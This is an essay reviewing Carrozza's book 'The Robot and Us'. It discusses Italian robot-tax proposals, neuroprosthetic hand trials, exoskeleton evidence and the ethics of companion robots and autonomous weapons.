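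The worry about jobs persists in Italy. Quotidiano Sanità's *Se il robot fa meglio, chi perde il posto e la pensione?* (30 November 2026) argues that automation in health care may improve treatment but reduce employment and social contributions, and so endanger young people's future pensions. Contributions come from wages, so higher tax revenue from sales or profits would help pensioners only if the government transferred it to the pension system.

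Carrozza's colleagues in parliament had meanwhile proposed a milder version. The bill *Agevolazioni fiscali per l'impiego di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (Pastorelli, Locatelli and Marzano, 3 August 2017) proposed raising corporate tax by one percentage point, to 25%, for firms that rely mainly on AI and robots to carry out and manage production. A firm could avoid the increase by spending 0.5% of its revenue on retraining or staff welfare. Machines operated by a worker would not count.

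This comes close to Carrozza's own remedy, since it pushes companies to train people, but the incentive is too weak. A firm with revenue of €100 million and taxable profit of €5 million would pay €50,000 more in tax, but would have to spend €500,000 on retraining to avoid it. Looking at the tax alone, retraining would be cheaper only for a firm whose profit exceeded half its revenue, and few manufacturers come near that.

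Bocconi University in Milan preferred to do without a robot tax. In its evidence, summarised in LabParlamento's *Investimenti in competenze digitali e nuovi modelli di organizzazione del lavoro*, it recommended permanent training programmes, tax-deductible insurance against lost wages and long-term loans for retraining. It also thought Italian workers had less to fear than American ones. Bocconi's proposals are probably the best version of Carrozza's position, because they offer specific alternatives to the tax. But the training still needs funding, and her objection to a crude tax on robots is a weak objection to a small levy that would fund it.

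### A strategy across ministries

Carrozza told Corcos that the government needed a single strategy across ministries for Industry 4.0, the policy of connecting and automating factories. She said it should include health and the biomedical industry as well as mechatronics, automation and robotics, because future technologies would also come from genetics, new materials and bioengineering. She also wanted a national agency for research and innovation, with a programme proposed by the government and approved by parliament, so that people could work together instead of in isolation.

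Carrozza's proposal for a new agency applies the book's main idea to government, with ministries in place of academic disciplines. Self-driving cars, which she called a Trojan horse for bringing machines into society, show why this makes sense, because they raise legal, ethical and social questions that no transport ministry could answer alone. But a new agency can easily become another separate department. She was also asking the government to take charge of something that governments, including the one she had served in, had failed to organise.

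In 2021 she was still describing much the same problems. She told Bottos and colleagues that few of Italy's measures to support innovative firms really worked. Tax incentives helped companies buy machinery, but she said companies also needed to train staff and change how they operated. She also complained that Italian robotics suffered because its small and medium-sized firms were fragmented, and she wanted policies to help them form alliances and grow. Levi's figures, which come to about four workers per firm, support her point about fragmentation.

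Her criticism of machinery incentives is the most useful part of her industrial policy. It follows from her view that robots change how people work, and a government could act on it without first creating an agency. It is also slightly at odds with her opposition to the tax, because a state that subsidises machines while taxing wages already favours automation.

### Is trust the right measure?

The sociologist Elisabetta Ruspini (2019) reviewed *The Robot and Us* for the *Journal of Tourism Futures*. She found it clear and accessible, and wrote that it "helps us increase our trust in robots". She connected the book to robot receptionists, machines that carry towels and drinks to hotel rooms, and museum guides. In one of her examples, a driverless car collects guests at the airport, checks them in, sets up their phones as room keys and books a restaurant. She also hoped robots would help disabled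 and older people travel more safely.

Ruspini writes that people are still reluctant to trust robots, but that younger generations are less so, and that millennials are the most likely to choose a hotel with robotic service. She concludes that family hotels will find it easy to start using robots. This may be premature, since someone who books such a hotel for the novelty of a robot butler might feel differently on a later visit, when the robot makes a mistake.

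More trust in robots is an improvement only if it is justified. Carrozza made a similar point in 2021 when she compared a face-recognition system on a building's door with a heart-surgery robot. If the door system fails one time in a hundred, somebody waits outside for a few minutes, but the same failure rate in surgery would be a disaster. A good popular book should therefore make readers trust some robots more and others less, and Ruspini doesn't say whether Carrozza's does.

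Trust also has little to do with the fear, which Carrozza lists, that robots will take people's jobs. A hotel receptionist may have complete confidence in a robot and still worry that it will replace her. The better it works, the more reason she has to worry, and she needs to be able to trust her employer to keep her on.

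## Robots in medicine and the ethics of using them

People have to trust a robot far more when it connects to their own nerves. In *The robot inside us* (2019), the last chapter of the book, Carrozza writes that with a prosthetic hand the robot "is no longer outside of us, but on us". She had worked for years on artificial hands that would let people grasp things again and feel what they were holding. Through the neuroprosthesis, which connects to the nerves, she writes that the robot "converses with the intimate part of us".

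The hearing implant is a neuroprosthesis that already works well. In September 2020 Carrozza told Cipriani and colleagues that the hearing implant for profoundly deaf children was the most important achievement of robotics so far, though she added that it wasn't her own work. A hearing implant only has to send signals into the nervous system, while a prosthetic hand also has to receive commands from it.

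### Commands out, touch back in

The cover of the Springer series shows a robotic hand photographed in 2008 during LIFEHAND, a trial at the Campus Bio-Medico University of Rome. According to the series note in Carrozza's book, the trial tested whether an amputee could control the CyberHand, which her group had designed for picking up and lifting objects.

After an arm is amputated, many nerve fibres that once served the hand survive in the stump and stay connected to the spinal cord and brain, so they still carry commands when the patient tries to close the missing hand. *Decoding of grasping information from neural signals recorded using peripheral intrafascicular interfaces* (Micera, Rossini and colleagues, 2011), a paper Carrozza co-wrote, describes how the team read these commands in its only patient, a 26-year-old man who had lost his left arm after a car accident two years earlier.

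Surgeons inserted two electrodes into the median nerve and two into the ulnar nerve. Each electrode was a thin, flexible plastic filament with eight contacts. A computer then showed the patient pictures of three movements in random order: grasping with the whole palm, pinching, and bending the little finger. He tried to make each movement with the missing hand while the electrodes recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, in his nerves.

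Software removed the noise and sorted the spikes by shape. Shape matters because it depends on the size of the nerve fibre and its position relative to the electrode, so one contact can pick up several fibres and still tell them apart. For each attempt, the software calculated the share of spikes of each type:

f_i = n_i / N

where n_i is the number of spikes of type i and N is the total number of spikes. The team used shares instead of raw counts so that the result would depend on which fibres were active, not on how much activity there was overall. Finally, a classifier that had learned from labelled examples chose between the three movements and rest. It was right about 85% of the time, when guessing evenly among the four would give about 25%.

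The 85% accuracy figure comes from an analysis of the recordings after the sessions. During the sessions, the CyberHand moved when the nerve signal rose above a threshold, and in the trial's clinical report, *Double nerve intraneural interface implant on a human amputee for robotic hand*, Denaro and Ferreri (2010) write that the patient controlled all three actions in real time. The 85% also depended on retraining the classifier every day. When the team trained it only on the first day, accuracy fell to 72%. Micera and colleagues nevertheless describe daily recalibration as unnecessary, which seems generous, since without it the hand would get more than one command in four wrong.

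To return touch, the team used the same electrodes to send tiny pulses of current into the nerves. The patient felt sensations in particular parts of the missing hand, depending on which electrode contact delivered the current. He rated each sensation from 1 (barely noticeable) to 5 (uncomfortable), and faster pulses felt stronger. But he needed more and more current as the days passed, probably because scar tissue was forming around the electrodes, and after ten days the stimulation became less effective. The surgeons took the electrodes out after four weeks, as European health authorities required.

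According to the series note, the electrodes enabled "bidirectional communication" between the brain and the hand. The nerves did carry signals both ways, but Ciancio, Cordella and colleagues (2016) explain in *Control of Prosthetic Hands via the Peripheral Nervous System* that the experimenters, not the hand, triggered the pulses that produced the sense of touch. If the CyberHand had closed on a cup, the patient would have felt nothing unless an experimenter triggered a pulse.

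A later trial, published in 2014, closed this loop for another amputee. Sensors on the tendons of a different robotic hand controlled the current, so he felt more when the hand gripped harder. Blindfolded and unable to hear, he applied three levels of force correctly more than 90% of the time and identified three shapes with 88% accuracy. However, this hand took its commands from his arm muscles rather than his nerves, so neither trial had combined nerve control with touch from the hand's own sensors.

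The LIFEHAND patient's phantom-limb symptoms (feelings, often painful, in the missing limb) also eased. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because he was the only patient and spent four to six hours a day, six days a week, working with an attentive team.

### Hands and exoskeletons in 2025 and 2026

In *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication*, Cady, Lambrecht and colleagues (2025) tested an implant that needs no wires through the skin. They gave it to two men who had each lost a hand. One man had used it for more than two years by the time of the report, but he needed a second operation after a suspected lead failure, and half of the stimulation channels never recovered. Surgeons removed the other man's implant after 15 weeks because of an infection. The restored sensation did not significantly improve control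 in early tests, but the first man said it helped him with practical tasks.

Eighteen years after LIFEHAND, the hand on the cover is still mostly a research project, though some people have used related systems at home for three to seven years. Battaglia, De Marchis and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Interfaces for Bidirectional Sensory Restoration in Limb Prostheses*, conclude that these hands are feasible for selected patients. But the groups remain very small, and the review found too little evidence that such hands consistently improve quality of life or work better than ordinary muscle-controlled prostheses.

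Exoskeletons are closer to everyday use. Carrozza said in 2020 that helping people walk was the hardest task for wearable robots. In September 2026, *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet* (Kardoudi, 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised the sale of Eve, a personal exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft. Eve balances itself, so a person with a spinal cord injury can stand and walk indoors with both hands free for tasks such as stirring a pot on the stove.

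### Carrozza's conditions for medical robots

In a 2021 interview with Bottos and colleagues, Carrozza set out her conditions for using medical robots. Researchers must first show, in clinical trials with enough patients, that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. The device must also be proportionate to the patient's need. She thought an implant in the central nervous system was ethically justified only for extremely severe disabilities, because the operation is so invasive. Patients must also own the data their treatment generates and decide whether researchers may use it, partly to prevent companies from exploiting it.

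The second condition is harder to apply than it looks. In 2020 Carrozza had said that disability is a characteristic of society, not of the person. If so, the severity of a disability depends partly on the patient's surroundings, and a step-free home might reduce it as much as an exoskeleton would. A doctor considering an invasive device should therefore compare it with changes to those surroundings, such as a ramp, as well as with doing nothing.

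Her condition on data conflicts with another point she made in the same interview, that industrial and commercial robots improve faster than exoskeletons because they sell in larger numbers and their makers collect more data. Exoskeleton makers therefore have a strong reason to want every patient's data. A patient may need the exoskeleton to walk, so consent means little unless the patient can refuse to share data and still keep the device.

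On the first condition, Carrozza, who co-founded an exoskeleton company, admitted that researchers in her field had not yet fully demonstrated that robots were appropriate in rehabilitation. They had succeeded in some cases but not yet on a large scale.

The evidence has improved since then, mainly for people recovering from a stroke. *Effect of robot-assisted training for lower limb rehabilitation on lower limb function* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combined 12 articles covering 651 patients and found that training with a robot significantly improved how well patients could move their legs, but still described the robots' effectiveness as controversial. A few months later, *Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Gait Training in Stroke Rehabilitation* (Lee and Kim, 2025) stated that it was still not fully clear how much a robot adds to standard therapy.

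The studies are also small. The 12 articles average about 54 patients each. For arm training, Jin, Chen and Ma (2025), in *Effectiveness of robot-assisted task-oriented training intervention for upper limb and daily living*, found 15 suitable studies with 574 people, or about 38 per study. Carrozza asked for samples large enough to be reassuring, and these are probably too small for that.

A more basic problem is that a trial comparing a robot with a therapist can't show whether the robot's physical help in moving the arm contributes anything by itself. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, point out that robot therapy combines this help with intensive repetition, instant feedback and games. Suppose patients make 500 reaching movements in an hour with the robot and 100 with a therapist. If the robot group recovers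 better, the extra practice may be the whole reason. Even a hospital that cares only whether its patients recover should consider this when deciding what to buy, because a cheaper device that counts movements and runs the games, with no motors, might work just as well.

As of late 2026, the evidence for robot-assisted leg training after a stroke is slightly stronger than "not yet fully proven" suggests, but it is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the robot's motors.

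### Extending human limits

In the book, Carrozza takes a modest view of what such machines can do. In a passage from the Italian edition that Fossa quotes at length, she writes that robotics is meant to overcome human limits, but that research only moves these limits forward and never removes them. The systems that do this are also finite and imperfect, however well engineers design them. LIFEHAND fits this description closely, since the patient gained three movements but the artificial sensation weakened after ten days.

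In the same passage, Carrozza blames media exaggeration and unscientific books and films for the illusion that machines are infinitely powerful. She thinks people under this illusion feel frustrated when faced with a machine, and come to fear being dominated by technology and by those who know how to design it.

This explains some fears better than others. Someone who expects a robot uprising because of a film might well relax after visiting a robotics laboratory. But a machine doesn't need infinite power to be dangerous, and it is reasonable to worry about the people who control even a very limited one. Carrozza partly concedes this a few lines later when she writes that people can misuse robots whatever the designers intended.

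### Tool or person?

Fossa published his review in the philosophy journal *InCircolo* in December 2018. He praises how Carrozza moves between explaining the technology and reflecting on how people imagine it. He also notes the paradox that robots belonged to myth and poetry long before they belonged to science. He considers it essential to slow the imagination to the pace of science, because people who attribute human qualities to a machine that lacks them can deceive themselves, misjudge situations and suffer psychologically.

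Fossa's main argument is that the idea of a robot contains a tension. A robot is a tool to which people hand over heavy, dangerous or boring work. Because it can do the work by itself, it looks like the perfect servant, one that nobody need feel guilty about using. But Fossa observes that the nearest concept we have for such a thing is the slave, a person treated as a tool. Carrozza said in 2021 that the word "robot" stood for entirely servile labour in Karel Čapek's 1920 play about Rossum's robots, one of the first works to use the term.

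Engineers model robots on living things, as Carrozza does when she compares building a robot to building an alias. Fossa thinks we can hardly avoid seeing ourselves in a robot that has social skills or features designed to provoke a psychological response. He concludes that robots blur the old distinction between tool and person, and that philosophers need to re-examine concepts such as responsibility, understanding and freedom. He thinks Carrozza recognizes this need and begins to meet it.

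The review contains no real criticism of the book, so it would help to know whether Fossa was a colleague of Carrozza's at Sant'Anna when he wrote it. The review doesn't give his affiliation, but readers can judge his argument without knowing this.

Suppose the woman in Carrozza's kitchen is 84, widowed and alone most of the day, and the talking lamp is her main company. It reminds her to take her pills, praises her cake and asks how she slept. Her son wants to replace it with a newer model.

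If the lamp is a tool, he does it no wrong. That seems correct, since nothing about a lamp that measures flour suggests it would mind. But his mother may grieve for it, and her grief is real. Telling her that the lamp has no feelings probably won't help much, because according to Fossa, people respond to social robots even when they know the robots feel nothing. Carrozza's remedy of explaining the science works better against overestimating what the lamp can do. If she understands that it can't recognise a stroke, she will still call her doctor.

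In 2020 Carrozza suggested another way of seeing such machines, calling the robot an evolution of the comic strip and mentioning an article that traced it to the puppet. People can laugh and cry at a puppet without thinking it is alive, and nobody calls this deception. The widow may enjoy the lamp in the same way. But a puppet show ends, while the lamp talks to her every day, perhaps when her memory is failing. If she comes to believe that it misses her when she is out, her comfort depends on a false belief.

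The example supports Fossa's claim about how people behave and shows that the important duties are towards the widow, but it doesn't show that the lamp is more than a tool. Her son should ask whether he visits less because the lamp is there. Carrozza's conditions for medical robots are also useful here, though she didn't write them for the home. Someone should check whether the lamp reduces the woman's loneliness more than an extra weekly visit would, and who can listen to the sound it picks up.

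Carrozza agrees with Fossa that engineers can't settle such matters alone. In 2020 she told the sociologists that this was their moment, because social robotics raises questions about people and machines that engineering can't answer. But she is less attached than Fossa to a firm boundary between robots and living bodies. He thinks it crucial to remember how they differ, while she said in 2021 that some prostheses merge with the body so completely that distinguishing natural from artificial no longer makes sense. Both views can be right. A hand wired into someone's nerves may become part of that person without becoming a person itself, and stealing it would be much worse than stealing a tool.

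### The engineer's responsibility

In the book, Carrozza argues that people must discuss both the uses of robots and the responsibility of the engineer, because misuse is possible. She doesn't explain in the quoted passage what that responsibility is. She was more specific in the 2020 interview, when Roberto Cipriani asked whether she had ever faced a serious question of professional ethics.

Her first example was lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out a target by themselves. She had taken part in parliamentary debates about them and remained firmly opposed. "What is more terrifying?" she asked, adding that she had turned down every offer to work on weapons. But she had also learned in parliament that a question that looks clear from outside has geopolitical and industrial sides, and no simple solution. She said that one should look at the reasons of engineers who choose differently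 before judging them.

Carrozza rejects machines that select whom to attack, but she does not object to all military uses of robots. In the book she lists minefields among the places where service robots can spare people from danger, and in 2020 she mentioned bomb-disposal robots without disapproval.

Personal refusal is honourable but has a limited effect. Carrozza said in the same interview that practically every engineering discovery can do good or harm. By that reasoning, choosing biomedical work doesn't keep an engineer's results out of weapons, since a better model of walking could improve a military robot as well as an exoskeleton. Engineers who refuse still have a second duty, which the philosopher Tamburrini describes in the book *Etica delle macchine*. As quoted in *Recensione a Tamburrini, Etica delle macchine* (2020), Tamburrini calls scientists and engineers ethical lookouts,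 who can often foresee how others might use a technology and can warn the public.

Her other example was the neural implant, which can treat a disability but could also increase a healthy person's mental powers or change how they feel pain and emotion. She gave no rule for such enhancement in 2020, but one follows from her 2021 condition of proportion. If only an extremely severe disability justifies a brain implant, a healthy person shouldn't get one to improve their memory.

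That rule depends on the risk of the surgery and would weaken if implants became safer. It barely applies to devices that need no surgery. The exoskeletons that support factory workers' arms already enhance healthy people, and few would object to them. The book itself describes the purpose of robotics as moving human limits forward. An argument against enhancement would therefore need other grounds, such as pressure from employers or unfairness to people who can't afford it.

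Alfonso Molina raised both weapons and enhancement at the Rome presentation in November 2017. In his address, published by Fondazione Mondo Digitale, he called the book very important, especially because Carrozza, as a member of parliament, could inform other politicians. He compared its antidisciplinary approach to Edgar Morin's and Edward Wilson's calls for the unity of knowledge. He thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being, were a good starting point for the behaviour of social robots. But he found human ethics "more worrying", because robots will get their ethics from us.

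He used killer robots as his example. That year, more than 130 founders and directors of robotics and AI companies had signed an open letter against them, and an earlier letter had gathered over 20,000 signatures. The United Nations had set up a group of government experts, but its first meeting was cancelled because several member states hadn't paid their fees. The example illustrates his point well, since the obstacle had nothing to do with robots.

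Molina's argument works well for weapons, where somebody decides to build and use the machine, but it is less complete for the lamp in the widow's kitchen. A kind designer might program the lamp to keep her talking because she is lonely, and it might do this so well that she stops going out to see her friends.
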